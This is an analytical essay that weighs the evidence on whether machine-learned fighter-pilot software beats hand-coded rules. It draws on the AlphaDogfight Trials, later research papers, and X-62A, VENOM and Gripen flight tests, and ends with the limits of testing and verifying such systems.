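The first practice opponents followed simple scripts. Once PHANG-MAN was winning more often than losing, the engineers added harder ones, including earlier versions of PHANG-MAN, its individual flying networks and programs that imitated other teams' entries. There were eventually thirty opponents, besides self-play. The training program chose difficult opponents more often, but kept each one's share of the fights between 0.2 and 11.7 per cent. An agent may learn only one opponent's weaknesses if it practises against no others, and may forget how to beat an old opponent if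 it stops meeting it.

The engineers froze the three flying networks before training the selector, so it chose between fixed skills. No single flying network was best against every opponent or from every starting position, but the selector did at least as well against each opponent as the best of the three. In one fight against Conservative Shooter, the selector's jet overshot about 10 seconds in, recovered, and scored repeated hits between about 22 and 26 seconds.

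Lockheed compared thirteen versions of the complete program by running each one in 100 fights against each of three opponents. The first version won 157 of its 300 fights, lost 105 and drew the rest. The version the company entered won 191 and lost 57. All three opponents were learned programs that Lockheed had built, so these results show progress within one family of networks but don't show that learned programs beat hand-coded ones.

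The engineers trained the selector of one later version with rewards based only on hitting and being hit, leaving out the penalties for pointing away and flying low. It lost 59 fights, about as many as the entered version, but won only 150. The engineers restored the penalties in two later versions, which recovered most of the wins. They had also changed the starting positions, though, so the penalties may not explain all of the improvement.

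### The tournament

DARPA chose eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSys Science, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. They started work at the end of September 2019 and flew their programs against the organisers' in two trial events that winter. According to DeMay and colleagues, who ran the trials at APL, the leading programs were already flying in ways that resembled basic fighter manoeuvres after four months.

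The three-day final took place online in August 2020. On the first day the teams fought APL's programs. On the second they fought each other, with 20 engagements per pairing and starting positions that ranged from favourable to unfavourable. The four highest scorers then met in a knockout, with 20 engagements per match from neutral positions. Both jets were simulated F-16s. A fight ended when one jet ran out of health, or in a draw after 300 seconds.

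| Match on the third day | Result |
|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin against PhysicsAI, semi-final | 13–2 |
| Heron Systems against Aurora, semi-final | 17–2 |
| Heron Systems against Lockheed Martin, final | 16–4 |
| Heron Systems against a human F-16 pilot | 5–0 |

Aviation Today gave the final order as Heron, Lockheed Martin, Aurora, PhysicsAI, SoarTech, Georgia Tech, EpiSys and Perspecta. PhysicsAI entered the third day ahead of Aurora but finished behind it.

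The pilot, call sign Banger, had graduated from the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course, its most advanced training for fighter pilots. Heron's program beat him with quick shots at the merge. He survived the first passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring hard out of the geometric plane of the fight, and he still lost. Lockheed's program also won 5–0 against a graduate of the course, shooting from head-on and from the side and exploiting the pilot's mistakes.

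Johns Hopkins APL called Heron's program the "decisive winner". Five straight wins are good evidence that the program would usually beat that pilot under those conditions, but weaker evidence of how often. A program with a 55 per cent chance of winning each fight would still win all five about one time in twenty.

### How Lockheed lost the final

PHANG-MAN scored 7 per cent more hits than Heron's program in the final but lost 16–4, because it scored them from farther away, where each did less damage. Most fights ended in the first head-on exchange, often with Heron's jet nearly destroyed. When PHANG-MAN survived that exchange, it could generally get into a better position and keep it.

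Pope and colleagues noticed that their program seemed to break off its attack inside 800 feet to prepare for the next pass, while Heron's continued to attack. Under the damage formula, if two jets close at a steady speed with their noses on each other, the stretch from 800 to 500 feet makes up 12 per cent of the gun zone's length but accounts for about 23 per cent of the damage. A jet that stops shooting at 800 feet therefore does only about 77 per cent as much damage as an opponent that keeps firing down to 500 feet.

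The engineers suspected that the tenfold health they had used in training hurt PHANG-MAN in the tournament. A jet with that much health can survive a bad first pass and win later by positioning, so PHANG-MAN learned to prioritize positioning for the next pass, but in the tournament there often wasn't one. The engineers had also left the opponent's health out of the inputs, so the program couldn't adjust when an opponent was one hit from destruction.

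The published reward formulas suggest another cause. The reward for hitting the opponent falls to half strength at 1,000 feet and to under 2 per cent at 800, whereas the penalty for being hit stays near full strength down to 500 feet. Inside 800 feet, PHANG-MAN earned almost no reward for hitting its opponent but still risked a large penalty for being hit. Breaking off was sensible under that reward, but the reward didn't match the tournament's scoring.

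Lockheed's team suggested that their program might make a more trustworthy wingman than its record implied, in situations where self-preservation matters and head-on attacks aren't feasible. The argument suits Lockheed, the runner-up, but it is reasonable. Heron's program won the final comfortably but lost four jets in twenty fights. An air force might accept that loss rate for cheap uncrewed aircraft, but would be unlikely to accept it for jets with pilots aboard.

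### What the trials say about rules and learning

The top two programs were both learned, but that doesn't show that learning beat written rules. Pope and colleagues say the submitted solutions ranged from rule-based systems to pure machine learning, and neither they nor DeMay and colleagues give the method for all eight teams. SoarTech, which finished fifth, was co-founded by John Laird, one of the developers of TacAir-Soar. That history doesn't establish that the company entered a rule-based pilot, so its ranking can't be counted as evidence against written rules.

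Aurora's entry offers more direct evidence, because the team tried several methods in turn. Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues (2021), in *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)*, described five stages:

1. Proportional navigation, with an emphasis on perfecting basic techniques.
2. An expert system with state machines and objectives that pilots had designed.
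3. A network that first learned by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with the two earlier programs among its opponents.
4. Self-play among a population of networks, which could produce new tactics.
5. Hierarchical reinforcement learning, with a master network above specialised ones.

The specialists in the last stage had names such as "Tracker" and "Snapper", and Aurora hoped this visible structure would make the program easier to understand. The team also made training progressively harder. The network first started directly behind its opponent, then in less favourable positions, and finally directly in front of it.

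Aurora evidently thought learning was worth adding, though it already had a working rule-based pilot. This is moderately good evidence for learning, since the team had a competitive reason to keep whatever worked best. But the slides don't give scores for each of the five stages, so they don't show how much each one added or how good the expert system was. The later networks also practised against opponents that followed the written rules. Aurora concluded that performance and interpretability are hard to balance.

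A simpler test would be how often learned programs beat BUD FSM, APL's hand-coded state machine. All eight teams faced APL's programs, and Lockheed used them as a routine benchmark, with 25 matches against each of five opponents. Yet neither the organisers nor the competitors published the scores needed for this comparison. Pope and colleagues graph PHANG-MAN's progress against BUD FSM during one training run but do not state a final win rate in the text. DeMay and colleagues give no scores for the first day of the final.

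APL had a suitable scale for the comparison, because its training system rated programs with Elo, the method used for chess players. In Elo, a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76 per cent. Published ratings for BUD FSM and AlphaMav0, APL's best learned program, would have shown how far apart they were. Even then, the comparison would have been with a state machine that APL had designed to imitate a novice.

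Nothing in the organisers' account suggests that any team spent the year perfecting a purely hand-coded pilot with the same money and expert help that went into Lockheed's networks. The trials show that learned control can beat skilled opponents in this game, but not how close a serious rule-based entry could have come.

DeMay and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning also suited the game well because the simulation ran much faster than real time and its fixed rules were easy to turn into a reward. Fast simulation also lets engineers test more settings for a hand-coded pilot, but a hand-coded pilot doesn't need millions of fights to get started.

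### Perfect data, guns and a headset

Both programs always received exact data on the other jet's position, movement and turning. The gun's cone extended 1 degree to either side of the nose, which is 35 feet at a distance of 2,000 feet. If a sensor had placed the opponent 35 feet to one side of its true position, a jet that aimed perfectly at the reported position would have been on the edge of missing. Perfect information therefore favours a program that can aim very precisely over a human who can't, but it doesn't by itself favour learning over rules, because bad data would affect rule-based pilots too.

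In *The Future of Air Warfare*, an essay from CSBA, the think tank that published Stillion's study, Christopher Bassler argued that perfect data had turned the kills into a contest of reaction time at close quarters, which gave the AI a large built-in advantage. He also thought one-on-one gunfights were increasingly obsolete. He was unimpressed by the popular idea that an AI could win by turning harder than a human body can stand, because missiles already turn that hard.

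Banger wore a virtual-reality headset, and APL worked with current and former pilots to show him roughly the information that the AI received. The display enlarged the enemy aircraft, pointed to it when it was out of sight and flashed red when he was being hit. No real cockpit offers all of this. He couldn't feel the jet turning, a sensation that helps pilots judge how hard they are pulling, but he was also spared the strain of hard turns. The simulator therefore didn't consistently favour either side.

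The most serious objection concerns the head-on shots that decided so many fights. US Air Force training rules forbid them because the aircraft might collide, so Banger had practised fights in which neither side takes them. The simulation removed most of that danger. Pope and colleagues list only two ways for a jet to lose, gunfire and flying below 1,000 feet, so a program could keep its nose on an oncoming jet until the last moment without being penalised for risking a collision. An enemy in a real war could take that shot despite the training rules, so the tactic is relevant to combat. But the trials didn't measure how well it works when both aircraft might be destroyed.

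The organisers, DeMay and colleagues, conceded that the trials had "unrealistic characteristics", such as perfect information about both aircraft, and that technical and cultural challenges remained. But they said the trials were only a first step. DARPA had designed them to reduce the risk of a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution, which would move from simulation to small drones and then to full-size jets. This is a good defence of the trials as research, but it also means that the 5–0 results shouldn't carry much weight in a decision about real aircraft.

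They also denied that the aim was to replace pilots. Tim Grayson, who headed the DARPA office responsible for the trials, spoke of human-machine symbiosis, and Bassler likewise preferred to see AI as a "virtual second-seater" that handles the flying while a human manages the battle. This role doesn't affect whether the software can fight, but it lowers the standard the software has to meet, because an assistant that flies well under supervision can be useful even if nobody would trust it alone.

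Colonel Dan Javorsek, the DARPA manager who ran the programme, told Aviation Today that older pilots tended to trust automation too little, and that the system that pulls a jet up before it hits the ground had taken 40 years to reach an all-digital aircraft. He thought younger pilots might trust automation too much. The trials could contribute to either error, because sceptics can dismiss them on the grounds that the AI had perfect data, while enthusiasts may remember only its 5–0 win.

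### Later contests and their opponents

Researchers have since developed learned pilots for teams of aircraft and for missile combat. Many of their papers report wins over programs that don't learn, but the value of a win depends mostly on how good the losing program was.

*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) uses a weak rule-based opponent. The simulated jets fight in teams at close range and constant altitude. The scripted enemy turns towards the nearest jet, but only by a random fraction of the angle needed. If the target is 60 degrees to the left, it might turn 54 degrees at one step or 6 at another. It fires more readily as its nose lines up with the target, and occasionally flees at random. The researchers gave it more ammunition than the learned side, but this hardly makes up for its poor steering.

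The researchers used the script as the third of five training levels, after opponents that stayed still and opponents that moved at random, and never presented it as the best that hand-coded rules could do. At the last two levels, the learned pilots fought earlier learned pilots.

The paper's best-known figure is easy to misread for the same reason. In 1,000 three-against-three fights, the full system won 63.7 per cent, lost 16.2 per cent and drew the rest. Both sides used trained networks to fly, but only the full system had a trained commander to tell each jet whether to fight or escape and whom to attack. The other side chose at random, with a 75 per cent chance of fighting. The result is good evidence that choosing when to fight matters, but it doesn't compare learning with written tactics, and even a short list of sensible rules might choose better than chance.

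In one set of tests by Selmonaj and colleagues, most of the remaining losses came when two jets faced each other and fired at the same time, much as in the AlphaDogfight final. The original reward already penalised a jet for shooting down friendly aircraft, and the researchers also tried an additional penalty. It reduced these mistakes but produced more draws, and they went back to the original reward because jets trained with it won more often. A modest gain in wins wouldn't justify more friendly fire in a real aircraft, though the choice may be reasonable in a study of tactics.

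Simulated guns vary so much that win rates from different papers are hard to compare. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses realistic three-dimensional flight, but its gun zone is 8 degrees wide and reaches 3.5 kilometres. At full range the cone is about 490 metres across, compared with 32 metres in the AlphaDogfight Trials. With such a gun, precise aim matters less and positioning matters more. The paper leaves out missiles because their range and guidance could defeat the purpose of a dogfight. This is sensible for studying dogfights, but missiles decide most modern engagements.

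Opponents that use optimisation methods search for a good move, while scripted opponents follow one that a programmer chose. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) compares a learned agent with two such methods. One, particle swarm optimisation, starts with many candidate flight paths and repeatedly moves each towards the best ones found so far. The other, a game-theory method, looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own.

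The learned agent earned the highest median reward, with the least variation between runs. Each method had 50 runs, enough to reveal a large difference but not a small one. An agent that succeeded in 40 of 50 runs could easily have a true success rate from about 70 to 90 per cent. Reward also favours the learned agent more than a count of wins would, because training raises reward directly. Both opponents are more serious than a chase script, but neither uses a fighter pilot's tactics, so the comparison can't show how learning would do against well-written doctrine.

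### Missile combat

The learned policy in *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) is part of a hybrid system that uses learning only for tactics, so it controls much less than PHANG-MAN's. Every 0.4 seconds, it chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed, and decides whether to fire. Conventional flight controllers move the control surfaces, and separate hand-coded logic picks the target and the missile.

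This division lets the same policy work with different aircraft. An order to turn 20 degrees left means the same in any jet, whereas a network that moves an F-16's elevator directly has learned how an F-16 responds. Sun and Tan trained a policy only on the F-16, then used it without retraining to command four other types through controllers adapted to each one. It won 45.5 per cent of its fights on average. Fights can also end in draws, so this isn't necessarily a losing record, but the policy did not dominate. The experiment tested transfer between aircraft, so the result is only limited evidence on how learned control compares with hand-coded rules.

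The simulator includes six kinds of scripted opponent, from one that flies straight to others described as aggressive, tactical or standoff. Readers could learn little from an average win rate unless they knew how often each kind appeared. The simulator can also give a network the rule-based program's choices to imitate, so a learned policy may have learned some of its skill from the rules it is later compared with.

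Sun and Tan's test of missile guidance shows how much a better hand-coded method can achieve. They simulated the same long-range shot twice, at a target flying straight about 16 nautical miles away. With plain proportional navigation, the missile took 36 seconds to hit and arrived at Mach 1.35. With a hand-designed sequence in which it corrected its aim, climbed, and returned to proportional navigation at the end, it took 28 seconds and arrived at Mach 1.71. They treat this as a rough check, since it is a single case and the original flight data are missing. Still, a learned missile that beat only the plain version might have lost to the improved one, and a learned pilot that beats a basic script might likewise lose to a better script.

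Li, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, started from what may be the strongest rule-based opponent in these papers. The researchers, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, call it an "industry-leading expert agent". Their own laboratory developed it, so the description deserves some caution, but the program was at least meant to be good. The fights are beyond visual range, with several aircraft on each side.

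Their learned pilots choose from ten commands, such as turning, climbing, weaving from side to side or launching a missile, and a separate flight controller carries them out. One command is a notch, which is what human pilots call turning side-on to an enemy radar. The network learns when to use these manoeuvres, all of which people already knew and had named.

Training combines reinforcement learning with a form of evolution. Every 20 practice fights, the program creates five altered copies of the current network and tests each in ten fights. If the best copy clearly outscores the original, the program moves the original's parameters part of the way towards the copy's. The network also regularly fights the rule-based expert, and once its win rate against the expert passes a set threshold, the program adds a copy of the network to the pool of future opponents.

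Li and colleagues report that their method won more often than MAPPO, a standard way of training cooperating agents, and other baselines. This is mainly a comparison between ways of learning. Wins over the expert are harder to interpret because the network also trained against it and had many chances to find its weaknesses. The researchers warn that training against fixed opponents, or by simple self-play, can produce policies that fit those opponents too closely and do badly against unfamiliar ones. They try to prevent this with a changing pool of opponents, but a strong hand-coded pilot that the network had not trained against would be a much better test of whether this worked.

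## What test flights have shown

A network that trains in a simulator learns whatever physics the simulator contains, including its mistakes. Engineers call the difference between the network's performance in simulation and in a real aircraft the sim-to-real gap. Suppose a simulated jet starts to roll the instant the network commands it, while the real jet starts a tenth of a second later. At a roll rate of 180 degrees per second, the real wings will be 18 degrees behind the simulated ones, and the network may overcorrect one way and then the other. Hand-coded control has this problem too, because engineers usually tune it in a simulator.

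Much of the public evidence about the gap comes from one aircraft, the X-62A VISTA. This two-seat F-16 belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base, and engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft. The school's crews load an AI agent (a program that flies the jet) and can switch it off in flight. The table compares the X-62A's test campaigns with flights by two other fighters.

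| Flights | Opponent or threat | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | More than 17 hours under AI control | How the flights differed from simulation |
| X-62A, September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Closest distance and speed | Who won |
| X-62A, autumn 2025 (HAVE REMY) | Simulated missile | Over 100 test points | Share of missiles evaded |
| X-62A, April 2026 (HAVE HEAT) | Crewed T-38 | 27 intercepts in eight flights | Number of attempts |
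| Modified F-16, July 2026 (VENOM) | None reported | Dates only | Any measure of performance |
| Gripen E with Centaur, May–June 2025 | Crewed Gripen D on the third flight | Three flights | Number and outcome of engagements |
| Gripen E with Saab's own agents, reported November 2026 | Not stated | That the flights took place | Number of flights and outcomes |

### Air Combat Evolution

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) skipped the planned small drones and went straight from simulation to a full-size jet, which saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In December 2022, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each flew their own agents on the X-62A. The agents controlled a real jet, but their opponents and weapons were simulated. A safety pilot was aboard to take over.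 Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports that AI flew the jet for more than 17 hours.

Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said was to be expected. He didn't describe the differences, which could have been anything from a slightly wider turn than in simulation to aim that wandered enough to spoil the jet's gun shots.

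By September 2023 the team had made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to the Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). That averages almost 5,000 lines per flight. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reported that the team sometimes revised the flight-control software within a day. Retraining a network changes its weights, not lines of code, so many of these changes were probably to the software around the networks.

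The quick revisions are good evidence that engineers could respond when a flight differed from the simulation. They also mean that the 21 flights tested a series of different programs. A smooth flight in December 2022 is therefore weak evidence about the software in use the following September, which the team had rewritten several times by then.

That September, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 over a couple of weeks. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* reports that the pilots began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was the closing speed, as seems likely, the jets were 1.1 seconds apart at that distance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that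 the software flew the jet, but human operators locked onto the target for it.

Officials wouldn't tell Breaking Defense how many dogfights the AI had won, citing national security, and Hefron said that asking who won didn't capture the nuance of the testing. But Kendall said in December 2023 that DARPA had briefed him on its work pitting crewed fighters against uncrewed ones, and that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". It isn't clear whether he meant flights or simulations, and nobody outside the programme can judge how impressive the wins were without knowing how the test was structured.

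The distance between the jets also limited what these dogfights could show about winning. In the simulated tournament, Heron's program won most of its fights against Lockheed Martin in the first head-on exchange. Under the tournament's damage formula, a jet that closes at a steady speed and fires from 3,000 feet down to 500 does 84 per cent of its damage inside 2,000 feet. The X-62A stayed more than 2,000 feet away in 2023, though it came within 1,000 feet on Kendall's flight the next year. The test team had good reason to keep the jets apart, since they could collide, but the flights therefore hardly tested the close head-on attack behind the AI's most famous wins.

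### The switch nobody used

The dogfights are better evidence of whether the software stayed within its limits. The Defense Department says the team trained and tested the agents to avoid the ground and other aircraft, stay within the jet's safe limits, and follow combat training rules. Safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time, but none did during the dogfights. According to a DARPA video, the jet never broke human norms for safe flight.

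This is decent evidence, because the safety pilots were experienced, were watching closely and had their own lives at stake. But the claim about the switch covers only the dogfights, not the nine months of flights before them. The jet also had other safeguards. If an agent commands too hard a turn fifty times and a limiter reduces the turn each time, the safety pilot has no reason to touch the switch. Officials didn't say how many times the automatic safeguards stepped in, which would be more informative about the agent.

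*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights in September 2024 that tested a limiter on its own. A human pilot tried to push the X-62A past its safety limits, and the limiter passed all 14 test points. Because no AI agent was flying, the flights don't show how often one would have needed the limiter.

A safety pilot can keep a test flight safe even if the software is bad. Suppose an agent heads for the ground on one flight in 50 and the pilot takes over in time each time it happens. The test campaign would have no accidents, but an uncrewed jet with the same software would crash. To judge how the software would do alone, engineers need to know how often the pilot or another safeguard intervened, and what would have happened otherwise.

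DARPA also studied whether pilots trusted an AI to fly the dogfight while they managed the wider battle. At the University of Iowa, test pilots flew two-seat L-29 training jets with cockpit sensors that recorded their physical responses, which gave researchers clues about that trust. This could help show when people trust software too little or too much. But a pilot's calm is evidence that the software is reliable only if pilots relax when it is reliable and worry when it isn't.

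### Dodging a simulated missile

A project called HAVE REMY dealt with the sim-to-real gap more directly. In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that could evade missiles, and several participants described the work to Aerospace America.

Lockheed Martin began by training dozens of agents in simple simulations whose details varied at random, a method called domain randomisation. In one practice run the simulated jet might respond to a command after 0.05 seconds, and in the next after 0.15 (the numbers are illustrative). An agent that relies on one exact delay fails in many runs, so training favours agents that can cope with the whole range. Engineers hope the real jet's behaviour will fall within that range. If its true delay is 0.3 seconds, the training may not help. If engineers make the range very wide, the agent may fly more cautiously than one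 trained on the correct value.

The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators. In the last of these, students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to experience in the air. At least five agents then flew the X-62A, over about six flights in the autumn of 2025.

In the test flights described in Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), a two-person crew took off by hand, then chose an AI agent and a scenario on a tablet and started the run. The agent flew the jet against a simulated missile. Once it had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit, the crew took back control and either landed or set up another run. The flights produced over 100 test points, or about 17 per flight.

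The crew chose the threat and started the agent, which then flew the evasion without the pilot's help. OJ Sanchez, who then ran Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, Skunk Works, told reporters that a missile warning came in and the pilot "didn't have to do anything", according to Defense One (2026), but this is true only of the evasion itself. The flights didn't test whether software can detect a real missile and start evading it without a command from the crew.

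The agents mostly did what the crews expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving from side to side. Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said they sometimes did things he didn't recognise as traditional missile evasion. Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer who called one flight "extremely nauseating", remembered how one agent turned left. A pilot would normally bank left and pull, which presses the crew into their seats. The agent banked right and pushed, which also turned the jet left but lifted the crew out of their seats. It then dived.

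This manoeuvre might have been a clever escape or a sign of trouble. It is unclear from Wang's account whether the agent had done the same thing in the simulator. If it had, engineers could have foreseen the manoeuvre, and the agent's behaviour had transferred well, however unpleasant it was for the crew. If the manoeuvre first appeared in the air, it was an example of the gap between simulation and flight that the project was trying to close. Illness isn't a concern in an uncrewed jet, but airframes, like people, usually tolerate less force in this direction, so engineers would still want to know about such a manoeuvre in advance.

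The participants stressed that they weren't measuring how many missiles the agents evaded, and that in some scenarios escape was impossible. HAVE REMY therefore provides little evidence about whether an aircraft flown by the software would survive in combat. It also doesn't show how well the agents stayed within limits, since nobody published how many runs ended because an agent had exceeded one.

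The flights are mainly evidence about whether engineers can predict what an AI pilot trained by machine learning will do. Wu, Wang and a Lockheed Martin manager all agreed that the agents had transferred successfully from simulation to flight. Lockheed Martin called the transfer "robust" and said the project had tested algorithms that measure how closely an agent's flying matches its simulated performance. The company didn't publish the average difference between the predicted path and the one the jet flew, which would have quantified the gap.

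When an agent did something notable in flight, engineers recreated it in the simulator, and they could develop and test an update within hours. A failure is much easier to fix when engineers can reproduce it. But this helps only after the failure has happened, and in an uncrewed jet the first occurrence could destroy the aircraft and some of the data engineers would need.

### Intercepts with a real sensor

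The X-62A's tests had typically relied on simulated sensor data, as New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains. The flights also lacked an enemy who interferes with the jet's systems, opponents who don't cooperate, and missions other than air combat, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force drone test pilot.

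The HAVE HEAT flights of April 2026 filled part of the sensor gap. The X-62A carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that detects the heat of other aircraft. An AI agent used the pod's live data to steer towards a T-38, a crewed training jet. Chase Kohler, a spokesman at Edwards, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a human had locked onto the target in the earlier dogfights, but this time the AI did so itself.

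Real sensor data matter because small errors can cause large movements. Suppose the sensor reports that the target's direction has shifted by 0.1 degrees in a tenth of a second when it hasn't changed. That looks like a line of sight rotating at 1 degree per second. A jet using proportional navigation with N = 3 would start turning at three times that rate, or 3 degrees per second. Engineers can smooth the data, but smoothing also delays the jet's response to a real turn by the target. They can also add errors to a simulator, but only the kinds they have thought of.

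A safety pilot was aboard, as on all the X-62A's test flights, according to New Atlas. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) has a photograph of a two-person crew leaving for one of the HAVE HEAT missions.

Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reported the best-known result, 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. A company vice president said they showed that the AI could close the loop from sensor to action "effectively and reliably". The release doesn't include the number of attempts, which readers would need to judge reliability. An agent that succeeded in 27 of 28 attempts would be very reliable in these conditions, but one that succeeded in 27 of 60 would have failed more often than not. The release also omits how hard the T-38 manoeuvred.

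Lockheed Martin made the sensor and the agent, and has helped to maintain and upgrade the X-62A for decades. Its statement may be accurate, but a company chooses which results to announce. An independent evaluator would have defined a successful intercept beforehand and reported every attempt. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler's account for the Air Force, confirms that an agent used live infrared data to intercept an aircraft but doesn't give the number of intercepts.

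HAVE HEAT mostly resolves Ichaso's worry that an AI pilot may depend on perfect data, because at least one agent could fly a useful intercept from an imperfect sensor. But it tested only a small part of what winning takes, since the T-38 wasn't trying to shoot the X-62A down. It also isn't evidence that learned control is better than written rules. An infrared sensor measures direction well but doesn't measure distance directly, and proportional navigation needs only the rotation of the line of sight, so a hand-coded program might have managed many of the same intercepts.

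A parallel programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS tested another developer's agent on the X-62A, along with safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. The Air Force released no results for the rules. Technicians are now adding a radar to the jet, and Kohler expected more elaborate tests to resume in early 2027.

### A standard F-16

Only one X-62A exists, which limits how many flights developers can make with it. The Air Force and DARPA have therefore converted several ordinary F-16s under a programme called VENOM. According to DARPA, the conversion kit connects an AI agent to the jet's flight controls and sensors but leaves the core software unchanged. That should make it easier for the Air Force to rely on what it already knows about the aircraft, although engineers still have to check that the new connection works.

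*Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that pilots began flying the modified F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in June 2026 to check the equipment. An AI agent took control in the air a month later, after ground tests and simulations that began in 2024. A pilot stayed in the cockpit to monitor the agent and could take over with a switch.

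Neither the Air Force nor DARPA described an opponent or reported how well the agent flew. The flights show that an agent can control a fairly standard F-16. This is useful because many flights by several aircraft could eventually provide much better evidence. So far, the VENOM program has published nothing that helps outsiders judge whether the software can fight, stays within limits or fails in ways engineers can foresee.

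### Long-range combat in the Gripen E

Sweden's tests are the closest public evidence on the most important kind of modern air combat. In May and June 2025, the aircraft maker Saab flew a Gripen E with Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing. Osborne, in *Helsing And Saab-Developed Artificial Intelligence Flies Gripen*, reports that Centaur was trained by reinforcement learning.

The first flight was on 28 May. On the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D in a series of beyond-visual-range scenarios. The Gripen E tracked the other jet with its own sensors, and a radar plane supplied more data, TWZ reported. Centaur manoeuvred and signalled to the pilot when to fire, but the missiles were simulated. The pilot in the cockpit was ready to take over, according to Nordic Defence Sector.

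Saab (2025) said the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and switched off the command-and-control data in some runs. This is a good test because an enemy could jam those links, but its value depends on how much worse Centaur then performed, which Saab didn't publish. The company also didn't report who won the engagements. Marcus Wandt, its chief innovation officer and a test pilot, said only that "it is not a given" that a pilot would beat an AI-supported opponent.

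Accounts differ on how much Centaur did. Saab said that the aircraft gave control to the agent, which flew the manoeuvres itself. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reports that the first two flights used a simulator and that on the third a pilot followed the agent's commands. The remark about a simulator may refer to simulated opponents, but the accounts still conflict over who flew the aircraft. This matters because a pilot who carries out each command can ignore a dangerous one, whereas a pilot who is only watching has to notice the danger and take over in time. Saab was in a better position to know, but it had a reason to present the flights as fully autonomous.

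In November 2026 Saab announced more Gripen E flights in beyond-visual-range scenarios. The flights used Saab's own agents, not Centaur, according to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*. The agents trained in simulation, and Saab said the flights had validated their ability to fight beyond visual range. But it didn't say how many flights there were, what opponent the agents faced or how the engagements ended.

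Both companies emphasised the amount of simulated experience. In 2025 a Helsing executive said that Centaur had gained the equivalent of about 50 years of a pilot's flying in a few hours. By November 2026 Peter Nilsson, who heads Saab's advanced programmes, said that an hour of simulation could generate data equal to a billion hours (about 114,000 years) of human flying, according to Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen*. Such numbers measure computing power, and more simulated flying can't make up for an inaccurate simulator. If the simulated enemy missile loses speed too quickly, the agent will learn to turn away too late, and more practice will make it repeat that mistake more consistently.

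Nilsson acknowledged that turning successful flights into a dependable capability was the harder problem. Saab still expected its agents could enter operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*.

The Gripen flights are the most relevant public evidence on whether learned software can fight at long range, because they used a real fighter, real sensors and, at least once, a real aircraft as the opponent. But they show only that the software can take part in such a fight. They provide almost no information on how often an agent broke a limit or surprised its engineers, and the pilot aboard would have kept the flights safe whether or not one did.

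The Chinese contest described earlier did have a published winner, an AI that beat a remote human pilot in 90 seconds. But both aircraft were small drones, so the result is only weak evidence that a policy could handle the weight, speed and sensors of a fighter jet.

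## Whether a learned pilot can be checked and kept within limits

Test flights show only how a program behaved on those flights. If a program fails at random p times per hour on average, its chance of getting through n hours without a failure is e^(−pn), which drops to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. Engineers who want to be 95 per cent sure that failures are rarer than one in 100,000 hours therefore need about 300,000 hours without one, and they have to start again whenever they change the software. The 17 hours that AI agents flew on the X-62A in December 2022, even if they were failure-free, could rule out with the same confidence only failures more frequent than about one every six hours. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, warn that traditional methods may require hundreds of billions of hours of testing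 to show that an autonomous control system is safe.

Engineers would rather check the program itself, or add a second program that stops the first from doing harm. Both are partly possible with neural networks, but how well they work depends on what the engineers want to establish.

### Deterministic, predictable, explainable, verifiable

Critics of learned control tend to use these four words almost interchangeably, though they mean different things:

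- A program is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output.
- It is predictable if engineers can say before a flight what it will do.
- It is explainable if engineers can say afterwards, truthfully and in terms a person can follow, why it acted as it did.
- It is verifiable if engineers can show that it has a stated property for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried.

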